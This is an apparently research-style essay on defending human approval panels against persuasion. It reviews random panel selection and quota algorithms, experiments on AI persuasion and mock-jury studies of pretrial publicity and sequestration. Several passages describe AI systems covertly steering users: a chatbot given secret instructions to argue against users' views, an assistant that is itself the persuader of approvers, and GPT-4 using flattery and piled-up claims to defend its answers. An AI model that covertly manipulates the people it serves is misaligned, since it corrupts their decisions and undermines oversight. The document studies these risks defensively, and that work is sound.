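The private lottery works badly for small panels because their size varies too much. Blockene's committees average 2,000 members and stay between about 1,700 and 2,300, so the variation does little harm. If each of 60 people privately had a one-in-twelve chance of selection, the average panel would have five members, but 11% of draws would select fewer than three, too few to approve anything. A small organisation therefore needs a clerk or a program that selects exactly five people and notifies them, and an attacker can target either.

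Human approvers are also slower than the members of Algorand's committee, which vote within seconds of learning their role. A person may need a day to read a proposal, and during that day she may tell a colleague that she is on the panel. If she asks an AI assistant to explain the request, the assistant can infer that she is on the panel, so the draw is no longer secret if that assistant is the persuader. If the members discuss the proposal with each other, any swayed approver among them learns who else is on the panel.

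The computing models also assume a limit on how much of the pool the attacker controls, typically a third or a half. Secrecy and replacement stop an attacker from concentrating that share on one committee, but a message that sways most of the pool violates the assumption.

### Quotas that make the panel easier to predict

Organisations often want a panel with a particular make-up, which makes the draw easier to predict. Suppose an organisation takes one approver from each of five institutions, and three of the institutions have only four eligible people each. An attacker who sways those 12 people is guaranteed a majority. If the five approvers were drawn from 60 people without restriction, the attacker would have to sway 58 to be certain of one.

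Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a more complicated version of this problem. They invite a large random sample of the public and choose a panel from those who volunteer. The panel must meet quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Much of the research on selection algorithms has been about making volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow.

Giving everyone an equal chance of serving doesn't make a panel unpredictable, however. Suppose an organisation divides its 60 people into 12 fixed panels of five and draws one panel. Each person has a one-in-twelve chance of serving, the same as if five people were drawn individually. But an attacker who knows the panels can sway three people in one of them and succeed with a probability of 8.3%, compared with 0.03% with individual draws. For a 50% chance of success, the attacker needs to sway 18 people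 instead of 30.

Widely used algorithms have a milder form of this defect. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) explain that column generation, a standard technique, spreads the lottery over only a few of the possible panels, so some volunteers' selections are strongly linked. They propose maximising entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is highest when every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely. Drawing names at random until a panel met all the quotas would achieve this but take far too long. Their algorithm instead counts the panels that satisfy as many of the quotas as it can handle, draws from those with equal probability, and rejects any draw that breaks one of the remaining quotas.

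Within a 20-minute limit, the algorithm produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries, and more than 100,000 panels for 68 of them. The eight lotteries where it failed all had at least eight quota categories. De Azevedo and Gölz mention resistance to bribery as one benefit of unpredictability, but did not simulate an attacker with a budget. A second version of the algorithm keeps volunteers' chances of selection close to chosen targets, such as the most equal chances available, and then makes the draw as random as those targets allow. It worked on 48 of the lotteries with one widely used set of targets.

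Some members can be predictable even when the draw is as random as possible. De Azevedo and Gölz compared algorithms on 47 of the lotteries, and in at least half of these the new method was certain or almost certain to select at least one particular person. This can happen when only one or two volunteers have a trait that the quotas require, and an attacker could begin with those people.

Transparency can also make the panel easier to predict. Some organisers publish a list of about 1,000 possible panels and then pick one with a lottery machine, so that volunteers can check their chances. If the algorithm generated the list by independent random draws, then until the list is published the panel is as hard to predict as it would be without one. Afterwards there are at most 1,000 possibilities, compared with 5.5 million in the unrestricted draw from 60. Organisers worried about targeting would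 publish the list just before the draw.

### Volunteers who misreport their traits

An attacker could also try to place people on the panel. Volunteers for citizens' assemblies report their own traits, and someone who claims a rare trait may have a much better chance of being selected.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes how this can defeat Leximin, an algorithm that raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible. If including people with a certain trait lets the algorithm raise those chances, it may include them every time, so a volunteer who guesses the trait and claims to have it can be certain of a place. Minimax instead keeps the highest chance as low as possible. It resists lying very well but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

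Their compromise, Goldilocks, limits both extremes by minimising

highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance

where γ sets how much weight the lowest chances receive. If c people in a pool of n coordinate their lies, and every combination of traits in the pool is common enough, none of them can raise their own chance by more than roughly √c/n, up to a constant factor. Recruiting more volunteers therefore makes lying less useful. On real data, Goldilocks did nearly as well as Leximin on fairness and nearly as well as Minimax on resistance to lying.

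De Azevedo and Gölz prove that drawing evenly from all permitted panels also gives the best possible resistance, under a similar condition that enough volunteers have the traits needed to fill a panel. They show that without such a condition, no algorithm that treats similar people equally can prevent large gains from lying. To adapt their example to a panel of five, suppose the quotas require four urban members and one rural member, but the pool has five urban volunteers and 55 rural ones. An urban volunteer has an 80% chance of selection and a rural one less than 2%. A rural volunteer who claims to be urban raises her chance to 67%.

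If six swayed rural volunteers all tell this lie, the panel is compromised 35% of the time, against 0.54% for six swayed people in an unrestricted draw. An organisation choosing approvers from its own staff can check most traits against its records, which removes the easiest version of the attack. It would still have to check claims its records don't cover, such as an approver's independence from a particular supplier or political party.

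## Experiments on how far AI systems can shift people's views

The budget models assumed that every attempt to sway somebody succeeds. Real persuaders succeed less often, depending on who is talking, for how long, and whether the other person is paying attention. The largest comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning that they published their plans before collecting the data.

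### Debaters, canvassers and a faster opponent

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it in a text chat with a persuader, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effect is the difference between the two groups.

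The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They found 87 of the lay persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and half of them had held at least 10,000 such conversations.

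| Human persuaders | Average shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople chosen by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted people's views by about 13 points overall. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

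For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, a gain that could be due to chance.

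The researchers had more success when they slowed the AI down. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When they held it to roughly the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

The likely reason is that the unrestricted AI made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost all of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted them less well, and participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders had made things up. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers (Hackenburg, Tappin and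 colleagues), tested 19 models on 76,977 people. According to Simon's summary in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), packing in facts helped a great deal, while tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. This makes personalised messages less worrying, but it also means that an attacker doesn't need personal data.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. An AI and eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years each tried to persuade participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Linch objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may not be much evidence of how people make real donations, let alone larger decisions.

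### Limits on volume and warnings

Restricting how much an AI system can send an organisation's approvers, and how fast, instead of warning them to be careful, would probably remove only part of its influence. In the experiment, the cap removed 4.2 of about 14 points, which left the AI as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The cap made messages both shorter and slower, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. A cap on each conversation also doesn't limit the number of conversations. Three slow chats would deliver about as many claims as one fast chat, and nobody has tested whether their effects add up.

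*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom read a short notice before they talked to an AI. The notice said that such systems can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present evidence selectively. It cut the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no further detectable difference.

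Proportionally, that is more than the cap achieved (about 30%), though the topics, models and participants all differed. One argument for limits is that an approver might no longer read the notice by her two-hundredth request of the year, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants read it immediately before a single conversation. A limit on volume doesn't depend on her attention. It also makes checking feasible, because she can look up twelve claims but probably not 37, and the experiments suggest that she won't spot the false ones without checking. I expect the two measures to work better together, but no experiment has tested the combination.

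A label that says only "this is an AI" might make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

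### How long the effect lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In a follow-up survey of 2,782 participants from the debater experiments, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

Over shorter periods more survives. In a side test during Kalla's field experiment, a chatbot that praised social media moved people by 0.17 standard deviations compared with one that gave a balanced account, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, which allows comparisons between different scales.)

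This decay reduces the risk that an organisation's whole pool will drift over the years. The rotation example in which more than half of the pool is swayed after a year assumed that people stay swayed, but they apparently don't after one conversation. The decay offers less protection against an attacker who can time the conversation for the day before the vote or repeat it every week. No study has followed people through months of repeated, openly persuasive conversations.

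### The case that people don't listen

Tadepalli found very few signs that anyone is winning elections with AI systems, which should be happening by now if these systems can beat champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans then underperformed the polls. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and at most a fifth of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour. In OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations had reached a sizeable real audience.

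Tadepalli's explanation is that a participant in an experiment has already agreed to pay attention, while a canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Simon makes the same point and cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods. By that estimate, AI saves campaigns a useful amount, but the cost per person is still far from zero.

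Linch reaches a similar conclusion using a broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships and movements, and places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. A later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work, while software engineers, whose AI tools did become very good, adopted it much faster. Linch still expects AI systems to surpass the best human persuaders, possibly soon.

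The advertising evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and an advertisement is not a conversation. The texting figures are more convincing because they show that the process failed when hardly anyone replied.

Kalla's experiment tests the explanation directly. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot for whatever they liked. For some of them, it had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever there was an opening. Openings were rare, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of these users never encountered it. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one open argument.

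The covert effect was small partly because the argument never reached some people. Adjusting for them roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still small. A passing mention in a chat about something else seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. The typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences about basic income, while the typical open one had 212.

### Approvers who ask the assistant themselves

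When an approver asks an AI assistant to summarise a request, list the risks or explain a technical term, the conversation is about the thing she has to decide, and she wants a long answer, so neither obstacle in Kalla's experiment applies. The social media test is a closer match because the researchers paid people to discuss that subject with the chatbot. Its effect was about five times as large as that of the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

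How reassuring this is therefore depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who has to reach approvers from outside, by email, posts or advertisements, faces the same indifference as a political campaign, but one who controls the assistant, or is the assistant, does not. The people who run the organisation can address this second case in ways a voter can't, because they choose the assistant and can keep records of its conversations.

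Kalla points out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor could ask it the same question repeatedly and look for slanted answers. An organisation could do this with its past requests. Users might also notice something, since those with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But employees often can't choose which assistant they use.

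### Reviewers who challenge the answer

Professionals whose job is to check an AI system's work might be harder to persuade than survey participants. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees by Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues. The employees used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies whenever a consultant questioned its answer.

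When the consultant first challenged a recommendation, the replies typically added statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the large amount of unrequested data could lead users to override their own expert judgment, which fits the finding that the number of claims accounts for much of the persuasive effect.

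Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be the ones who challenged the model. A list of tactics doesn't show how often they worked. Users also want a model to defend correct answers, so an organisation would need to know how often reviewers drop an objection that was right.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer every time. It persuaded them 21% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Those who didn't learn the correct answers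 trusted it no less than other participants trusted an assistant that was always right.

These questions were deliberately hard. People in a preliminary test got them right less than half the time, and a specialist should do better in her own field. But approvers, like the participants who never learned the answers, seldom get feedback. Mixing harmful test requests with the real ones would give them some.

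Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to have a second AI system criticise the first. Checking facts outside the chat seems safer, because AI judges from different companies often err on the same cases.

### From a shifted opinion to a changed vote

An approver votes yes or no, so a 13-point shift matters only if it changes her vote. In the debater experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Kalla estimates that one open conversation would change support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points if the policy were on a ballot. If each approver had a 21% chance of being swayed, the risk of a majority being swayed on a panel of five would be about 7%, even if they responded independently.

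Approvers may well be harder to sway than survey participants, who give an opinion minutes after the chat and face no consequences for it. An approver has documents to read, perhaps a day to think, and her name on the decision. But a persuader can exploit her sense of duty by arguing that a refusal would put people at risk. No experiment in this group made participants responsible for a consequential approval.

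These experiments also didn't measure whether the same message sways several people together. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moves 13 points, or that a quarter of people move 52 points and the rest don't move. If every approver started just short of saying yes, the whole panel would be won over in the first case and about one member in four in the second.

Orchinik and Rand report that the amount of persuasion differed substantially between topics and studies, which suggests that some of the variation may be shared between people. All the members of a panel decide the same request, so if some requests are easier to argue for, the members will tend to be persuaded on the same ones. The data from the debater experiments are public and include thousands of conversations about the same ten positions. Researchers could use them to estimate how much persuadability depends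 on the topic, although ten topics is a small number and none was a request for approval.

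## Mock-jury experiments on people influenced before they are chosen

Participants in mock-jury experiments have to reach a verdict, often together, whereas those in most persuasion experiments only give an opinion. In many mock-jury experiments, some participants first read slanted news about the case. Lawyers call such news pretrial publicity, and it is the best-studied example of influence that reaches a pool of people before a panel is drawn from it.

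### Replacing jurors, questioning them or instructing them

Locatelli (2011), in *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, traces the problem to 1807, when Aaron Burr, a former US vice president on trial for treason, complained that a local newspaper had made an impartial jury impossible. The court decided that knowing about a case does not disqualify a juror unless the juror is too biased to decide on the evidence. American courts have mostly kept to that rule.

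American judges have three main remedies for pretrial publicity. A change of venue moves the trial to a place with less coverage, so the court draws its jury from a different pool. Judges rarely order one because it is expensive and can anger the community where the crime took place. Voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors, lets the judge exclude people who seem biased. An instruction to disregard the publicity relies on jurors to set aside what they have read. Judges can also postpone a trial in the hope that people will forget.

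In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the US Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor whom local newspapers had portrayed as guilty. The Court held that when prejudicial news is reasonably likely to prevent a fair trial, the judge should postpone the trial until the threat fades or transfer it to a county with less publicity.

*Skilling v. United States* (2010) shows how hard it can be to meet that standard. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the failed energy company Enron, argued that he could not get a fair trial in Houston, where Enron was based. The Court disagreed, noting that the Houston area had more than 4.5 million eligible jurors, that the coverage contained no confession, that four years had passed since Enron's collapse, and that the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts. It also found that the judge had questioned the jurors adequately.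 However, a city's size does not protect against coverage that sways the same share of people everywhere in it.

Alex Murdaugh's case involved both influence on a few known jurors and a defendant's reputation across a whole district. In May 2026 South Carolina's highest court threw out his conviction for murdering his wife and son because a court clerk had talked to jurors during the trial and influenced them. McDonald, Charalambous and El-Bawab (2026) reported in *Judge rules Alex Murdaugh’s retrial will have a change of venue* that in August the judge ruled the retrial could not take place anywhere in the original county's judicial circuit. Murdaugh's lawyers wanted Charleston, and the prosecution objected to the cost. Jurors in a new venue are less familiar with the Murdaugh family, but moving the trial would not stop another clerk from talking to them.

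### How much publicity changes verdicts

The standard older estimate comes from a 1999 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues. It combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between reading negative publicity and judging the defendant guilty. If half of all participants vote to convict, that correlation means about 58% of those who read the negative publicity do so, compared with 42% of the rest. A later master's thesis at Purdue University, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, combined 98 effects and found that publicity in a defendant's favour lowered perceptions of guilt.

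Judges have often dismissed these experiments as artificial, because many of them gave students a few articles and a short trial summary. *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) describes an attempt to answer that criticism with a "shadow jury", a group of volunteers who followed a real trial as it unfolded. Three New York police officers were on trial over the fatal police shooting of Sean Bell. The volunteers read testimony in six online sessions over ten weeks and then gave their verdicts.

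Of these volunteers, 115 lived in New York and had been exposed to the ordinary news for 14 months. Among those the researchers classified as biased towards the prosecution, 72.4% found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40.6% of those classified as biased towards the defence. We can't conclude from these figures alone that the news caused the difference, because people who already distrusted the police may have followed different coverage or remembered it differently.

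Results from a second group of 156 volunteers make the causal explanation more plausible. They lived in Boston, where only 5% of participants knew of the case, and the researchers decided which articles they read two weeks before the trial. Among those who read articles favouring the prosecution, 62.8% voted guilty on some count, compared with 40% of those who read articles favouring the defence. The journal version, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), also reports that people who had seen more publicity tended to be more biased.

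### Mixing exposed jurors with fresh ones

Courts often assume that jurors will correct one another. An organisation that adds fresh approvers to a panel with some swayed members makes a similar assumption, or at least assumes that the fresh members will still vote as they would alone.

Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, studied 648 students on 126 mock juries. Each student read articles damaging to the defendant, damaging to the victim or unrelated to the case. About a week later, they watched the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband and deliberated in groups of four to six. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of article, while on others about half had read one kind and half another.

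Some mock juries combined students who had read articles against the defendant with students who had read nothing relevant. These mixed juries reached verdicts much like those of juries on which everyone had read the articles. After the discussion, the unexposed students on mixed juries also rated the defendant's guilt higher than did unexposed students who had deliberated only with each other. Those on the mixed juries may have changed their minds or gone along with the others.

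Bias spread in the opposite direction in a second experiment. In *Your bias is rubbing off on me*, Ruva and Coy (2020) put 495 students on 96 juries and showed them a 21-minute edit of the trial of a babysitter accused of killing a baby. Some students had read articles that cast doubt on the baby's parents, and others had read articles against the babysitter. The doubts about the parents spread to unexposed jurors during deliberation and made them less inclined to convict. The bias against the babysitter did not spread, and after deliberation the students who had read the articles against her no longer differed significantly from unexposed students in their verdicts.

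The University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt* reports that juries on which everyone had read the articles against the parents acquitted every time, and those that mixed such readers with unexposed students acquitted 81% of the time. Juries on which everyone had read the articles against the babysitter convicted only 38% of the time. There were about 16 juries of each kind, so one jury's verdict changes these figures by about six percentage points.

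Ruva and Coy suggest that talking about reasonable doubt made the jurors more lenient, which would have given more weight to the doubts about the parents and weakened the bias against the babysitter. This could help an approval panel whose members agree to refuse when in doubt, because an attacker wants them to approve. However, bias against the defendant still spread in the 2017 experiment, which used the same legal standard. Ruva and Coy also point out that the articles about the parents offered another explanation of the baby's death. A persuader with a complete alternative story might therefore influence a discussion more than one who only attacks somebody's character.

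This weakens the case for dilution. If two swayed members could always win over a third during discussion, the attacker would need only two on the panel. With six of the 60 people swayed, the risk would then rise from 0.54% to 7.4%. That assumption is pessimistic, because the experiments found that swayed jurors influenced others on average, not that they always won them over. The experiments also don't show what a single swayed member can do, because about half of each mixed jury had read the slanted articles.

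Mixing members who have heard opposing stories may work better than mixing swayed members with fresh ones. In the 2017 experiment, 84% of the students who had read articles against the victim voted not guilty after deliberating among themselves, compared with 64% of those who had deliberated on mixed juries. Ruva and Guenther conclude that opposing slants can make decisions less biased. But deliberating with people of different biases did little to change how the students interpreted the evidence, so the improvement depended on having both biases on the jury.

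The experiments also indicate how bias spreads. Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues (2021), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, cite a study of recorded deliberations in which jurors mentioned facts from the publicity that had never come up at the trial. Other jurors corrected them less than half the time. On an approval panel, a member who hasn't seen the persuader's message might likewise be unable to tell that a colleague's "fact" came from it. Collecting votes before discussion would prevent this spread, but not the original exposure.

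### Asking jurors whether they can be fair

Bakhshay and colleagues wrote their brief in support of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers, so it argues for one side. They wanted judges to ask prospective jurors what they had seen and heard about a case, instead of only asking whether they could be impartial. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against Tsarnaev and left the choice of questions largely to trial judges.

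In a 1975 experiment described in the brief, about 150 mock jurors read negative or neutral publicity, and the researchers removed everyone who admitted they could not be impartial. Among those who remained, 53% of the people who had read the negative publicity voted guilty, compared with 23% of the others. If five people who had passed this screening voted independently with these probabilities, the chance of a guilty majority would be 56% in the first group and 8% in the second.

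Robertson, Yokum and Palmer (2019), in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, found much the same in a civil case. Half of their participants read an article that portrayed the defendant in a medical malpractice case very negatively, and the rest read an irrelevant one. The researchers then used questions based on Supreme Court guidance to ask participants whether they could be fair, and showed them a 32-minute trial. The hostile article led to more verdicts against the defendant and larger awards for pain and suffering.

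The participants' answers did not help identify who was biased. People were equally likely to admit bias whichever article they had read, and those who admitted it were no more likely to find the defendant liable. Some may have been unaware of their bias, and others may not have wanted to look unfair. In further experiments, Robertson and colleagues asked whether other people who had read the same article would be biased. Participants readily said yes, including many who had read the irrelevant article, so screening people with this question would have excluded too many.

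An organisation that asks its approvers whether anyone has influenced them should therefore expect sincere but uninformative answers. Robertson and colleagues suggest that courts could exclude people who have seen prejudicial material, whether or not those people believe they can be fair. Exposure is easier to establish than bias, and an organisation could partly check it using its own AI assistant's records.

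Excluding people who have seen a persuader's message works badly when nearly everyone has seen it. In the shadow-jury study, 85% of the New York participants knew of the Bell case. If the same share of a pool of 60 had seen the message, excluding them would leave nine people. An attacker who then swayed five of the nine would have a 64% chance of compromising a secretly drawn panel of five. In the full pool, the attacker would have to sway 30 people to have a 50% chance. The exclusion would protect the organisation from the broadcast message, but an attacker approaching people individually would need to sway far fewer of them.

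### Instructions, an educational video and waiting

Telling jurors to disregard publicity assumes that they know which of their beliefs came from it. Bakhshay and colleagues describe several experiments in which mock jurors remembered information from news articles as trial evidence, often with great confidence. A juror who makes this mistake can follow the instruction faithfully and still vote based on the news. In the shadow-jury study, the effect of publicity persisted despite the evidence presented and repeated instructions.

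Strengthening the instruction to ignore publicity sometimes makes matters worse. Locatelli had participants read either a neutral article or one reporting that the suspect in an assault case had confessed, had a criminal record or had resisted arrest. After reading the trial transcript, they received standard jury instructions, an instruction to ignore publicity, or that instruction plus a warning that publicity can be unreliable. Among people who had read about the confession, the strongest instruction increased guilty verdicts. Locatelli suggests that they resisted being told what to think or that trying to suppress the information made them think about it more. Among those who had read about the criminal record, though, stronger instructions weakened its influence.

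The federal court for the Western District of Washington also produced a video to teach jurors about implicit bias, meaning bias that people don't notice in themselves. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the video would counteract publicity. The researchers randomly assigned 330 students to read either articles about a murder case or unrelated ones. An average of nine days later, the students saw the trial, and some watched the video first. Those who had read about the case were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the difference. The court had not designed the video to counteract publicity, so a more specific lesson might work better.

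In contrast to these failures, a short notice tested by Orchinik and Rand roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect. Timing may explain the difference. Participants read the notice before the conversation and could doubt the chatbot's claims as it made them, whereas jurors receive instructions after absorbing the news. Another possible reason is that the notice concerned a specific persuader. If timing is the reason, an organisation should warn the whole pool early, because warning the panel after the draw would be too late. No experiment has compared these two timings.

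Waiting seems to weaken the influence of some kinds of information. In a 1990 experiment with nearly 800 mock jurors, which Bakhshay and colleagues also describe, a 12-day delay reduced the effect of factual publicity but not that of emotional publicity. New Yorkers were still biased 14 months after the shooting, whereas the effects of the AI conversations mostly disappeared within five to ten months. But a single conversation is much less exposure than the coverage of a famous case, which can return to the news many times before the trial.

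### Bruschke's case for a weaker effect

Communication researcher Jon Bruschke thinks psychologists have greatly exaggerated the influence of pretrial publicity, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. He cites a study in which people read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one of them could recall the name. He also points out that real defendants often wait six months to two years for trial, while experimenters usually wait weeks at most, and he questions the choice of studies in an influential 1997 review.

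He has evidence from real cases too. In a study of all federal murder trials over three years, defendants who received a lot of publicity were convicted as often as those who received none, and conviction rates were highest for those who received a little. Among those convicted, defendants who received more publicity tended to get longer sentences. A second study, of federal murder and bank robbery cases in three cities, had similar results.

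The shadow-jury study is the most direct reply to the point about delay, since the New Yorkers first heard of the shooting 14 months before the trial. People can also forget a name but keep the impression that went with it. Steblay and colleagues found larger effects in studies with longer delays, the opposite of what forgetting should produce, although those studies may have differed in other ways. However, the Purdue thesis found that the size of the effect differed between published and unpublished studies, which is a reason to take Bruschke's concern about the choice of studies seriously.

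The court records are harder to interpret than the experiments. Famous cases may attract better lawyers, and their judges may question jurors more carefully, which could hide an effect of publicity. Convictions may also be too common for publicity to raise the rate much. Bruschke puts the chance that someone charged with a felony is found guilty at 99%. Experimenters tend to choose closer cases, in which a small influence can change the verdict.

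Publicity can probably change verdicts when the evidence is ambiguous, but its effect across ordinary trials may be small. The ambiguous cases are the relevant ones for an organisation, because an attacker who can choose the wording of a request will make it look borderline.

### Finding people whom the message missed

The only remedy that avoids these problems is to use jurors who never saw the publicity. Bakhshay and Haney (2018), in *The media’s impact on the right to a fair trial*, call moving the trial the only consistently successful remedy. They studied 20 California death penalty cases from 1979 to 2005 in which the defence asked for a move. Judges agreed in only six of the 19 cases with a known outcome, and in none of the cases with the most negative publicity. So few cases are weak evidence of how judges decide in general, but they suggest that an organisation shouldn't leave the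 decision to whoever would have to pay for the move.

Moving a trial works when publicity is local. Hardly anyone in the Boston sample had heard of the Bell case, so a court could have found plenty of unexposed jurors there. Moving the trial would not have solved the problem for the marathon bombing, because people all over the country had watched the coverage. The influence of an AI system that talks to millions of people may not be confined to one area either. Choosing approvers from another city or company helps only if the system hasn't reached them too.

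An organisation could prepare for this by keeping a reserve of approvers at another institution who use a different AI assistant and receive none of the same briefings. It would have to set up the reserve before a campaign starts, because people cannot unlearn what they have heard. It would also need to check that the campaign had not reached the reserve, such as by regularly asking the reserve and the usual approvers the same questions about subjects they might have to decide on.

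Courts can do that check more easily because news coverage is public. Bakhshay and Haney collected 1,831 newspaper articles, and a judge can read the same articles before deciding whether to move a trial. Private conversations with an AI system leave no such record unless somebody keeps one. If the message also differs from person to person, reading one approver's conversations won't reveal what the others have heard. An organisation could then mistake a pool that a persuader has thoroughly targeted for one that nobody has tried to influence.

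## Evidence on isolating approvers and collecting votes before discussion

Once an organisation has chosen a panel, it can isolate the members from outside contact, have them vote before discussing the request, or make sure they don't all rely on the same source of information. Courts have the longest record of isolating members. The best evidence on keeping judgments separate comes from experiments in which groups guess quantities, such as the number of sweets in a jar.

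### Jurors in a hotel

Sequestration means keeping jurors together for all or part of a trial, usually in a hotel, while court staff guard against outside contact. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described sequestered jurors whose telephone calls and family visits were monitored and whose newspapers and television were censored. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes a partial version, in which jurors sleep at home but stay together and isolated during the trial day. In November 2026 a judge in Buffalo ordered partial sequestration for the jurors who will decide whether the man convicted of the 2022 Tops supermarket shooting receives the death penalty, according to WKBW's *Tops mass shooting trial jurors to be partially sequestered, judge orders* (2026).

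Sequestering jurors in a hotel mainly protects against someone who already knows who is on the jury. During a 2024 fraud trial in Minnesota, someone offered a juror a bag containing $120,000 to vote for acquittal. The judge responded by planning to sequester the jury, which would make a second approach harder.

American courts very rarely sequester juries. Tom Munsterman, who directed the Center for Jury Studies, told the Los Angeles Times he would be surprised if they sequestered 100 a year out of 150,000 jury trials. Welty mentions a 2008 study that put the share at 24%, but suspects that it used an exceptionally broad definition of sequestration. One reason is cost. Sequestering the jury cost nearly $3 million in O.J. Simpson's murder trial and about $360,000 in Casey Anthony's. Another reason is the strain on jurors. One Simpson juror said the isolation made him "stir-crazy", and jurors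 in another trial secretly built a television antenna from a coat hanger.

Evidence about how isolating jurors affects verdicts is mostly anecdotal. The Simpson jury deliberated for only about four hours, and some lawyers and social scientists blamed its long isolation. Jurors who are desperate to go home may give in to the majority, but one fast verdict isn't enough to show that this happened.

Munsterman had a different explanation. He believed the Simpson jurors had lived so closely together that they learned each other's reactions to the evidence long before they were allowed to discuss it. Housing jurors in a hotel keeps outside persuaders away from them, but it also gives a juror who has already been swayed more time with the others.

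Researchers disagree about how much harm early discussion does. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises work by Kerr and Jung (2018), who found that discussing evidence before deliberation can bias verdicts. But in *Speaking rights*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman (2002) found that such discussions in civil trials did not appear to lead to prejudgment.

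### New York lets its jurors go home

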